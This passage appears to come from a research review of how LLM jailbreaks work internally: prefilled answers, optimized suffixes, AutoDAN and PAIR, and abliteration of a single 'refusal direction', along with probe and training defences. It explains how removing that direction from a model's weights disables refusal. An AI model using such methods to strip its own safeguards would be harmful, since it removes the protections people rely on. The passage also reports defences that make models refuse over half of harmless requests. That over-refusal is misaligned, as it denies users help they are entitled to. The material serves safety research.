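How well the short continuation works depends on the model's existing safety training. With this defence, average attack success was 7.5% on Llama-3.1-8B but 60% on Ministral-8B. The probe kept average attack success at or below 5% on all five models tested, including Ministral. This suggests that a model can represent an answer as harmful without tending to refuse.

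Both versions also worked better against very long harmful openings. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the original Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four benchmarks. The version trained on openings refused 47% to 61%, the short continuation caught 79% to 94%, and the probe caught at least 99.7%.

On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of answers, compared with 8.6% for the guard model. The probe's figure seems to leave out the model's own refusals, since Gemma-2-9B refused 14.0% of these requests without any defence. Training on openings is harder to assess because Zhang and colleagues report 12.8% for it but describe their measure as the increase over the original model. Over-refusal nearly doubled if 12.8% is the increase, but hardly changed if it is the total.

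Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is, because it reuses computation the model has already done. The guard model takes almost 500 milliseconds to process an answer of 10,000 tokens. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the next check, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the checks off.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the probe survives further fine-tuning. Their results support this for prefilled answers but not for prompt attacks. After 1,000 steps of harmless instruction training, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful openings of 100 tokens, whereas 50 steps cut the refusal rate of the model trained on openings from 90% to 10%. But with the probe running on Gemma-2-9B, AutoDAN's success rate rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 50% after 500 steps of harmless training. Zhang and colleagues report no attack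 designed to fool the probe itself.

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, found a possible reason why a second look helps. They tracked a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal in a model's activations as it read a prefilled answer. Both weakened, but only the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests. Their defence records both signals just before the answer begins and strengthens the refusal signal whenever it drops too far. This substantially reduced the success of prefilled answers on four open models, including the recent Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B.

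### Training from easy to hard

A model can also learn to resist harmful text deep in an answer without training on interrupted answers. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed only the order and staging of preference training. They started with three open models whose refusals had been removed, so that all the safety they measured came from this training.

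Kumar and colleagues first had each model answer the training requests. If its answer resembled the safe response in the training pair more than the unsafe one, they ranked the pair as easy. They split the ranked pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty, introducing harder pairs gradually within each stage. Preference training normally penalizes a model for moving away from a fixed copy of the starting model. They replaced that copy after each stage, which let the model keep changing.

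| Model | Prefilled answers | Optimized suffix | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6 → 29.1 | 23.6 → 10.4 | 33.6 → 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 → 23.5 | 31.6 → 13.4 | 48.0 → 31.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2 → 15.3 | 16.4 → 2.7 | 30.8 → 8.8 |

*Attack success rate in percent after ordinary preference training and after staged training.*

All five attacks were held out, since the training pairs contained only ordinary requests with complete responses. Three of them adjusted their prompts to each trained model, which is a harder test than replaying old prompts, but each covered only 40 requests. For PAIR, one of these three, the improvement on Llama-3-8B was no larger than the variation between training runs.

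Staged training affected later parts of the answer more than ordinary preference training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, ordinary preference training made each token about 27 times less probable than before safety training, while staged training made it about 8,000 times less probable (both figures are geometric averages). Kumar and colleagues say this explains why the models resisted prefilled answers better. It may, but staged training also reduced harmful answers to plain requests, from 23.5% to 9.9% on average. The models had become better at refusing in general, and no experiment separated that improvement from the larger effect on later tokens.

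The side effects were small. The models refused at most 1.1% of harmless XSTest requests, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Training took no more steps than ordinary preference training. Training and evaluation for the 45 runs in the main experiments took 450 to 600 hours on one graphics card, or roughly 10 to 13 hours per run.

Cleaning the data may also have mattered, though both methods benefited from it. In one of the two public datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, a judge model rated 82% of the supposedly safer responses as unsafe. The researchers kept only about 11,000 of the 93,000 pairs. Preference training on the full data would often have rewarded harmful answers.

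### Deciding before answering

If the start of a response largely determines the rest, a developer can put a safety decision there. In *ShallowDefend*, the model writes one line about what the user really wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the decision is correct for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless, so training needs no judge.

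The researchers aimed this training at multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. They trained on five families of such attacks. Three of the five test sets used attacks absent from training, and one of those three consisted of attacks written by people.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of five test sets | 40.1 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 6.6 |
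| Attack success, human-written attacks | 62.0 | 41.5 | 77.7 | 24.8 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests | 10.0 | 20.4 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| Refusals of harmless XSB requests | 30.0 | 54.4 | 15.6 | 56.8 |

*All figures in percent.*

The protection carried over to new attacks, but the models also refused far more harmless requests. On XSB, another test of over-refusal, both models refused more than half of the harmless requests. The researchers call the loss of helpfulness modest, which understates it. A second version of the training, which used a judge model to score the replies and allowed the model to redirect the user to something safe, raised over-refusal by a similar amount on Llama. On Qwen3-8B it raised over-refusal less, to 16.8% on XSTest and 42.6% on XSB, but it also stopped fewer attacks.

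Ablating the format showed that most of the safety gain came from the decision line. Without it, the trained Llama model resisted human-written attacks less well than the original model. Removing the line about the user's intent reduced safety much less. When the researchers wrote a decision to refuse into the response, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they wrote in a decision to comply, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still resisted most attacks, so training had also changed how they wrote the reply.

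The decision to refuse did not hold once harmful text followed it. The researchers forced this decision and then supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply, much as Lyu and colleagues had inserted harmful text into a refusal. The trained Llama model resisted short harmful passages, but its resistance fell gradually as they grew longer. With longer passages, the trained Qwen3-8B was hardly safer than the untrained version. Like other attacks that write into the reply, this one matters mainly for open models. For hosted models, the larger gap in the evidence is that the attacks followed fixed scripts, while a real attacker could change approach after each refusal.

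## Is refusal controlled by a single direction inside the model?

A probe can recognise a harmful answer from a model's activations even when the model tends not to refuse, so recognising harm and refusing may be separate processes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in activation space that controlled refusal in each model they studied. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. Later experiments support the finding that one direction can control refusal, but they suggest that what the direction represents is more complicated.

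### Finding, removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues recorded a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at the template tokens that follow the request. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

This difference in means is the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives a slightly different one, so they used a separate set of requests to choose the most effective. To remove the direction from an activation x, they first scaled r to length 1, written r̂, and then subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

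x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

They did this at every layer and every token. To add the direction, they used x′ = x + r at a single layer.

Suppose each activation in the library's assistant contained only two numbers. The average activation is (5, 4) for questions about endings, which the assistant refuses, and (2, 0) for questions it answers. The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

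A new question about an ending has the activation (6, 3). Its component along the direction is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Removing that component gives (6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8). Adding r to (2, 1), the activation of an allowed question, gives (5, 5). This raises its component along the direction from 2 to 7, a little above the average of 6.2 for refused questions.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models, all now old, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and very few of 100 harmless ones. Removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, such as when Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

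Removing the direction changed little else. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school maths moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse.

Anyone who has a model's weights can make the removal permanent, and Arditi and colleagues tested this equivalent version on requests from HarmBench.

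| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

*Attack success rate in percent.*

Llama-2's default system prompt contains safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. With those guidelines, the larger Llama-2 models rarely gave harmful answers even with the direction removed. Further tests suggested that the wording of the guidelines was only part of the reason. In these models, at least, something other than this direction can prevent harmful answers.

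### From control to explanation

The experiments show that the direction causally affects refusal. Adding it is enough to make a model refuse, and most of the models seldom refuse without it.

But the experiments don't show where the model computes refusal. Removing a direction at every layer and token would block refusals computed in many different places, as long as they all acted through that direction.

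It is also unclear what the direction represents. The model refused the harmful requests in one set and answered the harmless requests in the other, so the difference between the two averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this, saying that the name "refusal direction" described what the direction did and that it might represent harm or danger.

### A separate direction for harmfulness

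To separate the two meanings, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, added harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template.

At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests had similar activations whether the model went on to answer or refuse them. At the end of the template, activations grouped by whether the model would answer or refuse, so harmful requests it would answer had activations similar to those of harmless requests it would answer.

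Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction, which is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. They compared it with the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone did not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

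| Request | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

*Typical answers to whether the request could cause harm.*

A reader of the team's LessWrong forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The team agreed that the refusal direction may simply promote words associated with refusing. This weakens the result for harmless requests, because "No" was already the correct answer and promoting that word would not change it. The result for harmful requests is more convincing, because adding the refusal direction made the model deny that a harmful request could cause harm, and a harmfulness signal should do the opposite.

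The harmfulness signal also seems harder to erase than refusal, since it was largely unchanged after models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal and tested it on persuasive harmful prompts that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. The detector flagged 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

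However, Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness pattern only at the last token of the request, not at the neighbouring positions they examined. Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A single harmfulness direction may therefore be as much of a simplification as a single refusal direction.

### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model has only one refusal direction. They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. The search favored directions that caused refusals when added and that, when removed, prevented refusals without changing answers to harmless requests.

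The directions they found controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing their direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference in means therefore probably includes components that aren't needed to control refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They chose perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ and considered every combination

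r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. These combinations form a cone. With two directions, the cone is the wedge between them, and every arrow in the wedge has to work as a refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The higher-dimensional cones contained more directions that worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

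A cone of refusal directions doesn't prove that a model has several separate mechanisms for refusal. At a given layer, removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged. But later layers compute new activations from the altered ones, so the removal can affect the other direction there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers.

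They therefore introduced a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the other's strength in the activations at any layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this condition. Each new one tended to be less effective than the last, but all worked better than random directions.

On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these independent directions together steadily increased attack success, which suggests that they affect different parts of refusal. But it took at least four of them to outperform the single difference-in-means direction, so one direction captures most of what is needed to control refusal in that model.

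A direction that can control refusal isn't necessarily one the model normally uses. Adding an optimized suffix to a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, but the search for that suffix explicitly aimed to do this. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction towards example answers produced with the original refusal direction, which may have made the results more alike.

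### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds involved crime or hate speech, while others involved incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treated the model as human.

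On Gemma-2-9B, directions calculated from different samples of the same kind of request were nearly identical, with average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. Directions for different kinds varied much more. The cosine was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, but 0.13 between general safety refusals and incomplete questions.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The next table gives results for four of the directions on Gemma-2-9B. Each cell shows the percentage of requests refused, first among those the model should refuse and then among harmless ones.

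| Direction calculated from | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as human | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete questions | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| Requests for help with crimes | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Requests for professional advice | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Joad and colleagues emphasize that the directions have similar effects at the highest strength, but the model refuses nearly everything there, so the effects can't differ much. The intermediate strengths are a better test. The human-like direction at strength 60 and the crime direction at strength 30 both produce 66% over-refusal, and the model refuses 100% and 98%, respectively, of the requests it should refuse. The two directions give nearly the same trade-off, but the crime direction needs less strength. These figures need some caution,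 because over-refusal at the weakest strength was well below the 50% reported without steering, and a direction that promotes refusal should not lower over-refusal.

The directions also changed the stated reasons for refusal. In Gemma, all refusals produced with the human-like direction were about the model's nature or limits, while all those produced with the advice direction were about safety or ethics. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the human-like direction most often produced refusals about safety.

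Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction based on safety refusals, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 100% to at most 15% in every safety-related category. In the four categories unrelated to safety, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the test requests, so those refusals must depend partly on something else.

Most directions based on one kind of refusal had little effect on a test that mixed all the kinds. On Gemma, no such direction eliminated more than 14% of refusals. Joad and colleagues report 81% for a direction based on all 11 kinds and take this as evidence of a shared core. But in their appendix, that direction averages only 46% over five random samples of prompts, and the 81% matches the best result from a different way of choosing prompts. Even within one safety dataset, two sets of 32 refused prompts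 gave directions that eliminated 2% and 76% of refusals, so poor transfer could come from the choice of prompts rather than from different mechanisms for different kinds of refusal.

### Shared and redundant features

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared core. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that were most selectively active on refused requests. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear on all 11 lists. That is impossible, because by their own counts some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features. The overlap is still large, but lists this long may include many features that have little to do with refusal.

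A more selective experiment gives better evidence for the shared core. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues combined only the top ten features into a direction and added it to the activations. Refusal and over-refusal generally rose together on Gemma, much as they had with the original directions, while random features had much weaker effects.

Some refusal features may be backups that stay inactive until others are suppressed. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for small sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into compliance. They also looked for interactions between features and found evidence of such backups.

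Redundancy may help explain why a single direction controls refusal so well. If the main features and their backups all act along roughly the same direction, removing that direction everywhere disables them together. Removing only one feature would leave its backups working. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly across the range of models that Arditi and colleagues used.

### How the choice of prompts shapes the direction

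Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so the difference in means reflects all three.

In the library example, suppose the first number tracks whether a question is about a novel and the second tracks whether the assistant will refuse. If the allowed questions are mostly about opening hours, the averages (5, 4) and (2, 0) give the direction (3, 4), which mixes topic with refusal. If the allowed questions are instead about how novels begin, their average might be (5, 0), and the difference would be (0, 4), which reflects only refusal.

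Joad and colleagues' results seem to contain this kind of confound. They took requests for five of the 11 kinds of refusal from the CoCoNot dataset but took the harmless requests for comparison from WildGuardMix, so each CoCoNot direction includes whatever distinguishes the two datasets. The CoCoNot safety direction had cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.72 with the four other CoCoNot directions, while the WildGuardMix safety direction had similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 with the same four. The two sets of safety requests may also differ in content, so the source of the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

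Joad and colleagues calculated a direction from the difference between harmless requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. If the usual direction tracked only the decision to refuse, the two should have been similar. Their cosine similarity was about 0.10, or 0.39 when the usual direction was calculated from a different benchmark. When they compared refused and answered harmful requests, the cosine similarities with the usual direction were roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

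This result suggests that the usual direction is a poor guide to over-refusal, and it conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones at the end of the template. The teams used different models and slightly different token positions, and some of Joad and colleagues' comparisons included only a few dozen refused harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that the over-refusal direction only partly matched the general refusal direction, and that activations for over-refusals varied along more dimensions.

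Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested whether matched prompts improve the direction. They used a language model to build pairs of prompts that share a sentence template and differ only in the part that should cause a refusal. On Qwen3-4B, directions from 64 such pairs changed refusal more than directions of the same length from separately collected sets. This held for safety prompts, ambiguous questions and questions about things the model could not know.

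The test favoured the matched directions, because Itai and colleagues built the test pairs in the same way. The safety pairs also share only their wording, not their topic. One, for example, contrasts a tutorial on picking a lock with one on planning meals. Petrov (2026) did match pairs by topic in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, and found that the resulting directions had almost no effect on refusal in one 2-billion-parameter model, though the test had only ten harmful prompts.

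These results show that the direction depends heavily on the comparison used to extract it. Matching makes the direction easier to interpret because fewer differences can explain it, but doesn't necessarily make it better at controlling refusal.

### Refusing for safety and for lack of knowledge

Models should also decline questions that they lack the knowledge to answer. If these refusals use the same mechanism as safety refusals, training one kind could change the other. Itai and colleagues found only a small overlap in Qwen3-4B, where the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of 0.19. Two random directions in a space with 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the overlap is probably not accidental.

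Changing one kind of refusal did affect the other. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked who played a fictional character in a film, and the model did not recall the character. After they subtracted the safety direction, it confidently named an actress who does not exist. Weakening safety refusals may therefore also make a model more likely to invent answers.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger overlap with more closely matched prompts. The study used 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format: a request that a model should refuse for safety, a similar one that it should decline for lack of knowledge, and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the cosine similarity between the safety and knowledge directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

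They also divided each direction into a shared part, with length 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, with length 0.32 to 0.39. This adds no independent evidence, because both lengths follow from the cosine c:

shared part = √((1 + c) / 2), specific part = √((1 − c) / 2).

Even two perpendicular directions would have a shared part of 0.71 by this measure. The cosines themselves are the useful result.

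A classifier trained on the safety requests and their answerable versions was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge requests. A classifier trained on the knowledge requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety requests, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal first commits the model to refusing, and that later layers specify the reason.

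The choice of topics may explain part of the overlap. Son and colleagues' prompts covered subjects such as personal data and cybersecurity abuse, and a request for a fictional person's phone number could raise privacy concerns as well as require information the model doesn't have. Itai and colleagues drew their knowledge questions from ordinary trivia and compared directions from different layers. The true overlap for typical questions could lie between the two estimates.

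### Which claims still stand?

The best-supported claim is that one direction can control refusal. The evidence comes from experiments that add and remove the direction in many open models, and directions found in similar ways still affect refusal in newer small models such as Qwen3-4B. This control is a serious weakness in safety training, because disrupting one narrow part of a model's activations can undo much of what the training achieved.

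More than one direction inside the model affects refusal, but a single direction can still be enough to control it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, stopping it from refusing may not require removing all of them.

There is good evidence that the refusal direction is not the model's representation of harm. The clearest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' questions about harm, although directions calculated from harmful and harmless requests can still mix refusal with harm. It is too early to say that every kind of refusal has its own mechanism, because the apparent differences depend on which prompts researchers compare.

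No one knows how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but most of the later experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion. Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on leading commercial models without access to the activations.

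## What do successful attacks change inside the model?

Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations makes it answer harmful requests. Most attackers can't edit activations, though, and can only change them indirectly through the prompt.

Researchers have proposed three explanations of how jailbreak prompts succeed. An attack may make a harmful request look safe to the model. It may leave the harm recognisable but stop the refusal signal from affecting the answer. Or different attacks may work in different ways. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct, because teaching a model to recognise disguised harm won't help if it already recognises the harm and answers anyway.

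### Do attacked requests look safe to the model?

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language, which let them control exactly what made an input unsafe. Each input combined a task with material to perform it on, and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe, much as designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not. Safety training then taught the models to give a fixed refusal to unsafe combinations.

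To see how a model represented an input, Jain and colleagues compared its activation with the average activations for safe and unsafe inputs:

τ = distance to unsafe average − distance to safe average.

A positive τ means the input looks more like a safe one. In the library example, the assistant's average activation is (5, 4) for questions it refuses and (2, 0) for questions it answers. A plain question about an ending has the activation (5, 3), which gives τ = 1 − 4.2 = −3.2. If an attack moves the activation to (2, 1), τ becomes 4.2 − 1 = 3.2, and the question now looks more like an allowed one.

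Jain and colleagues found that safety training separated safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, most clearly in the later layers. Successful attacks moved unsafe inputs towards the safe cluster, and the more effective attacks moved them further. After one version of preference training, success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2% depending on the attack. They also isolated the change that safety training had made to the weights. This change had a large effect on unsafe inputs but almost none on safe inputs or on unsafe inputs altered by an attack, so the attacks seemed not to trigger it.

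The two clusters also appeared in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but the main evidence about attacks comes from the artificial language. The measurement started at the last token of the input, where a model is already preparing its answer. An input the model is about to answer could look safe there even if the model had represented it as harmful at an earlier token, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on real models.

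*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, tested seven attacks on five models, all now old. The researchers trained classifiers to separate plain harmful requests from safe ones at each layer, then applied them to harmful requests modified by the attacks. For most attacks, the classifiers labeled the requests safe in roughly the first ten layers, but they were less accurate there. In Llama-2 7B, their accuracy reached about 99% only around the tenth layer.

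Three attacks that place the request inside a story or a programming task looked safe in every layer of Llama-2 7B. PAIR and AutoDAN, which search for effective rewordings or readable prompts, looked harmful again by the final layers. Some attacks may therefore succeed because they look safe, but others succeed even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

### How a suffix blocks refusal

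Optimized suffixes leave the harmful request intact. Arditi and colleagues tested one on Qwen 1.8B by running 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. They measured how closely the activation at the last token matched the refusal direction. The match was strong for the requests alone and with random suffixes, but the attack suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests.

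Arditi and colleagues then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the request, but the suffix drew their attention to itself, and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply. Arditi and colleagues note that an earlier study found suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. The two results are compatible if models represent harm and refusal separately, but they tested only one model and one suffix.

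In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B. Each was optimized for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests. The strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested which later tokens a suffix acts through by blocking their attention to it in 1,000 successful attacks. Almost every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, while blocking attention from the answer's opening words stopped an attack only occasionally.

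The template tokens do more than help produce an agreeable opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied such an opening themselves, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. Suffixes therefore also weaken refusal in a way that a prefilled opening does not replace. This fills a gap in Qi and colleagues' account, which explained suffixes by their effect on the first words of the answer.

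The next experiment used activation patching on 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made the same harmful request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had one that failed. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the output of the attention layers at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded. Extending the patch to the first few tokens of the answer made slightly more attacks succeed. Because the copied output combines information from the whole prompt, this result alone doesn't show that the suffix caused the effect, but together with the blocking experiment it is strong evidence that it did.

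They also measured how much of the attention output came from the suffix. If t is everything the attention heads write at the last template token in one layer, and s is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

share = (s · t) / (t · t).

For example, if t = (3, 4) and s = (3, 3), the share is 21/25, or 84%. The shares of all the tokens add up to 100%. In the upper half of the layers, optimized suffixes had about 1.5 times the share of other added text, including handwritten attacks, while the request's share fell to nearly zero.

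Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have a larger share. The strongest rank correlation in any layer was 0.55 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship also held among attempts that the model refused, so it isn't merely a by-product of success. The correlation still leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

If the attack succeeds by capturing attention, weakening that attention should stop it. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength.

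| Model | Attack success before | After | Change in general-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | −0.6 |

*Attack success in percent; changes in percentage points.*

Scores on an instruction-following test fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The method doesn't need to know which tokens belong to the suffix, so it is a fair test of the explanation. However, all the suffixes came from one search method, GCG, and nobody had designed them to survive this change.

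### Where the refusal signal forms

Like a prefilled answer, a suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the request's activations. Any sign in those activations that the request is harmful therefore survives the attack. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where that sign is strongest.

Hu and colleagues built 40 pairs of prompts that differed in a key word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three layers at a time, and recorded where this caused a refusal. Copying at the harmful word caused refusals from the early layers onwards. Among the other tokens, those immediately after the harmful word had the strongest effect, in the middle layers. The effect moved into deeper layers at later tokens, where it faded and then partly returned at the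 last token before the answer. They call this pattern a refusal trajectory.

The name may overstate the result. The activation just after "bomb" probably encodes the subject of the request as well as any tendency to refuse. Copying it could turn a question about cake into one about a bomb, which the model would then refuse in the normal way. The experiment locates information sufficient to cause refusal, but that information could be the harmful subject.

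To test whether the signal survives attacks, Hu and colleagues trained a detector on about 5,500 prompts, excluding known jailbreaks. It reads activations across several layers and all token positions and responds to the strongest local pattern. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless XSTest requests.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
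| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 88.3 | 96.5 | 85.4 |
| Readable attack prompt (AutoDAN) | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Prefilled answer | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

*Attacks detected, in percent.*

The AutoDAN result is the most informative because AutoDAN surrounds the request with other text. Text that comes after the request cannot change the request's activations, because of the order of the tokens, but text that comes before it could have weakened the signal from the start. When the detector averaged over positions instead of using the strongest pattern, its detection rate for AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to 0%, so the evidence of harm was apparently concentrated in a few positions.

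Hu and colleagues also optimized suffixes to evade the detector. It still caught 84.3% of them. Only 7% of the attacks obtained harmful answers, and the others often failed because the suffix had destroyed the meaning of the request. The optimization prioritized evading the detector over obtaining harmful answers, so an attacker who balanced the two might do better. The detector also depends on the model recognising harm, and Hu and colleagues warn that it may miss requests in Base64 or other encodings that the model fails to understand.

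### Do different attacks work differently?

The suffix experiments explain one kind of attack in detail. For *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which gave a dataset of 10,800 attempts. (That is 300 more than 35 times 300, and the extra 300 may be the unmodified requests.) They then trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attack would succeed.

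When the training data included every kind of attack in the test, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would have been right half the time. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the omitted attack averaged less than 70% in most cases and often fell below 50%. The probes did consistently better on omitted attacks for Ministral-8B, which had less safety training.

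Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. Much of the probes' failure on unseen attack methods could also be explained more simply if the probes learned which methods usually work. Success rates varied greatly between methods. On Ministral-8B, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe could therefore score well by identifying the method and predicting its usual outcome, but this would not help with a method absent from its training data. Testing this explanation would require training data in which every method succeeded equally often.

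The researchers also used the probes to change the models' activations as they answered. Pushing activations towards the pattern of failed attacks made the models refuse more plain harmful requests, and pushing the other way made them comply more. What the probes learned therefore influences refusal, even though it didn't transfer reliably between attacks.

The attention heads that He and colleagues examined provide more direct evidence of differences. In Llama-2 7B, they found one head that strongly promoted words of refusal on harmful requests and another that promoted words of agreement on safe ones. They measured each head's contribution to the first word of the answer and scaled the results so that normal activity equals 1.

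| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
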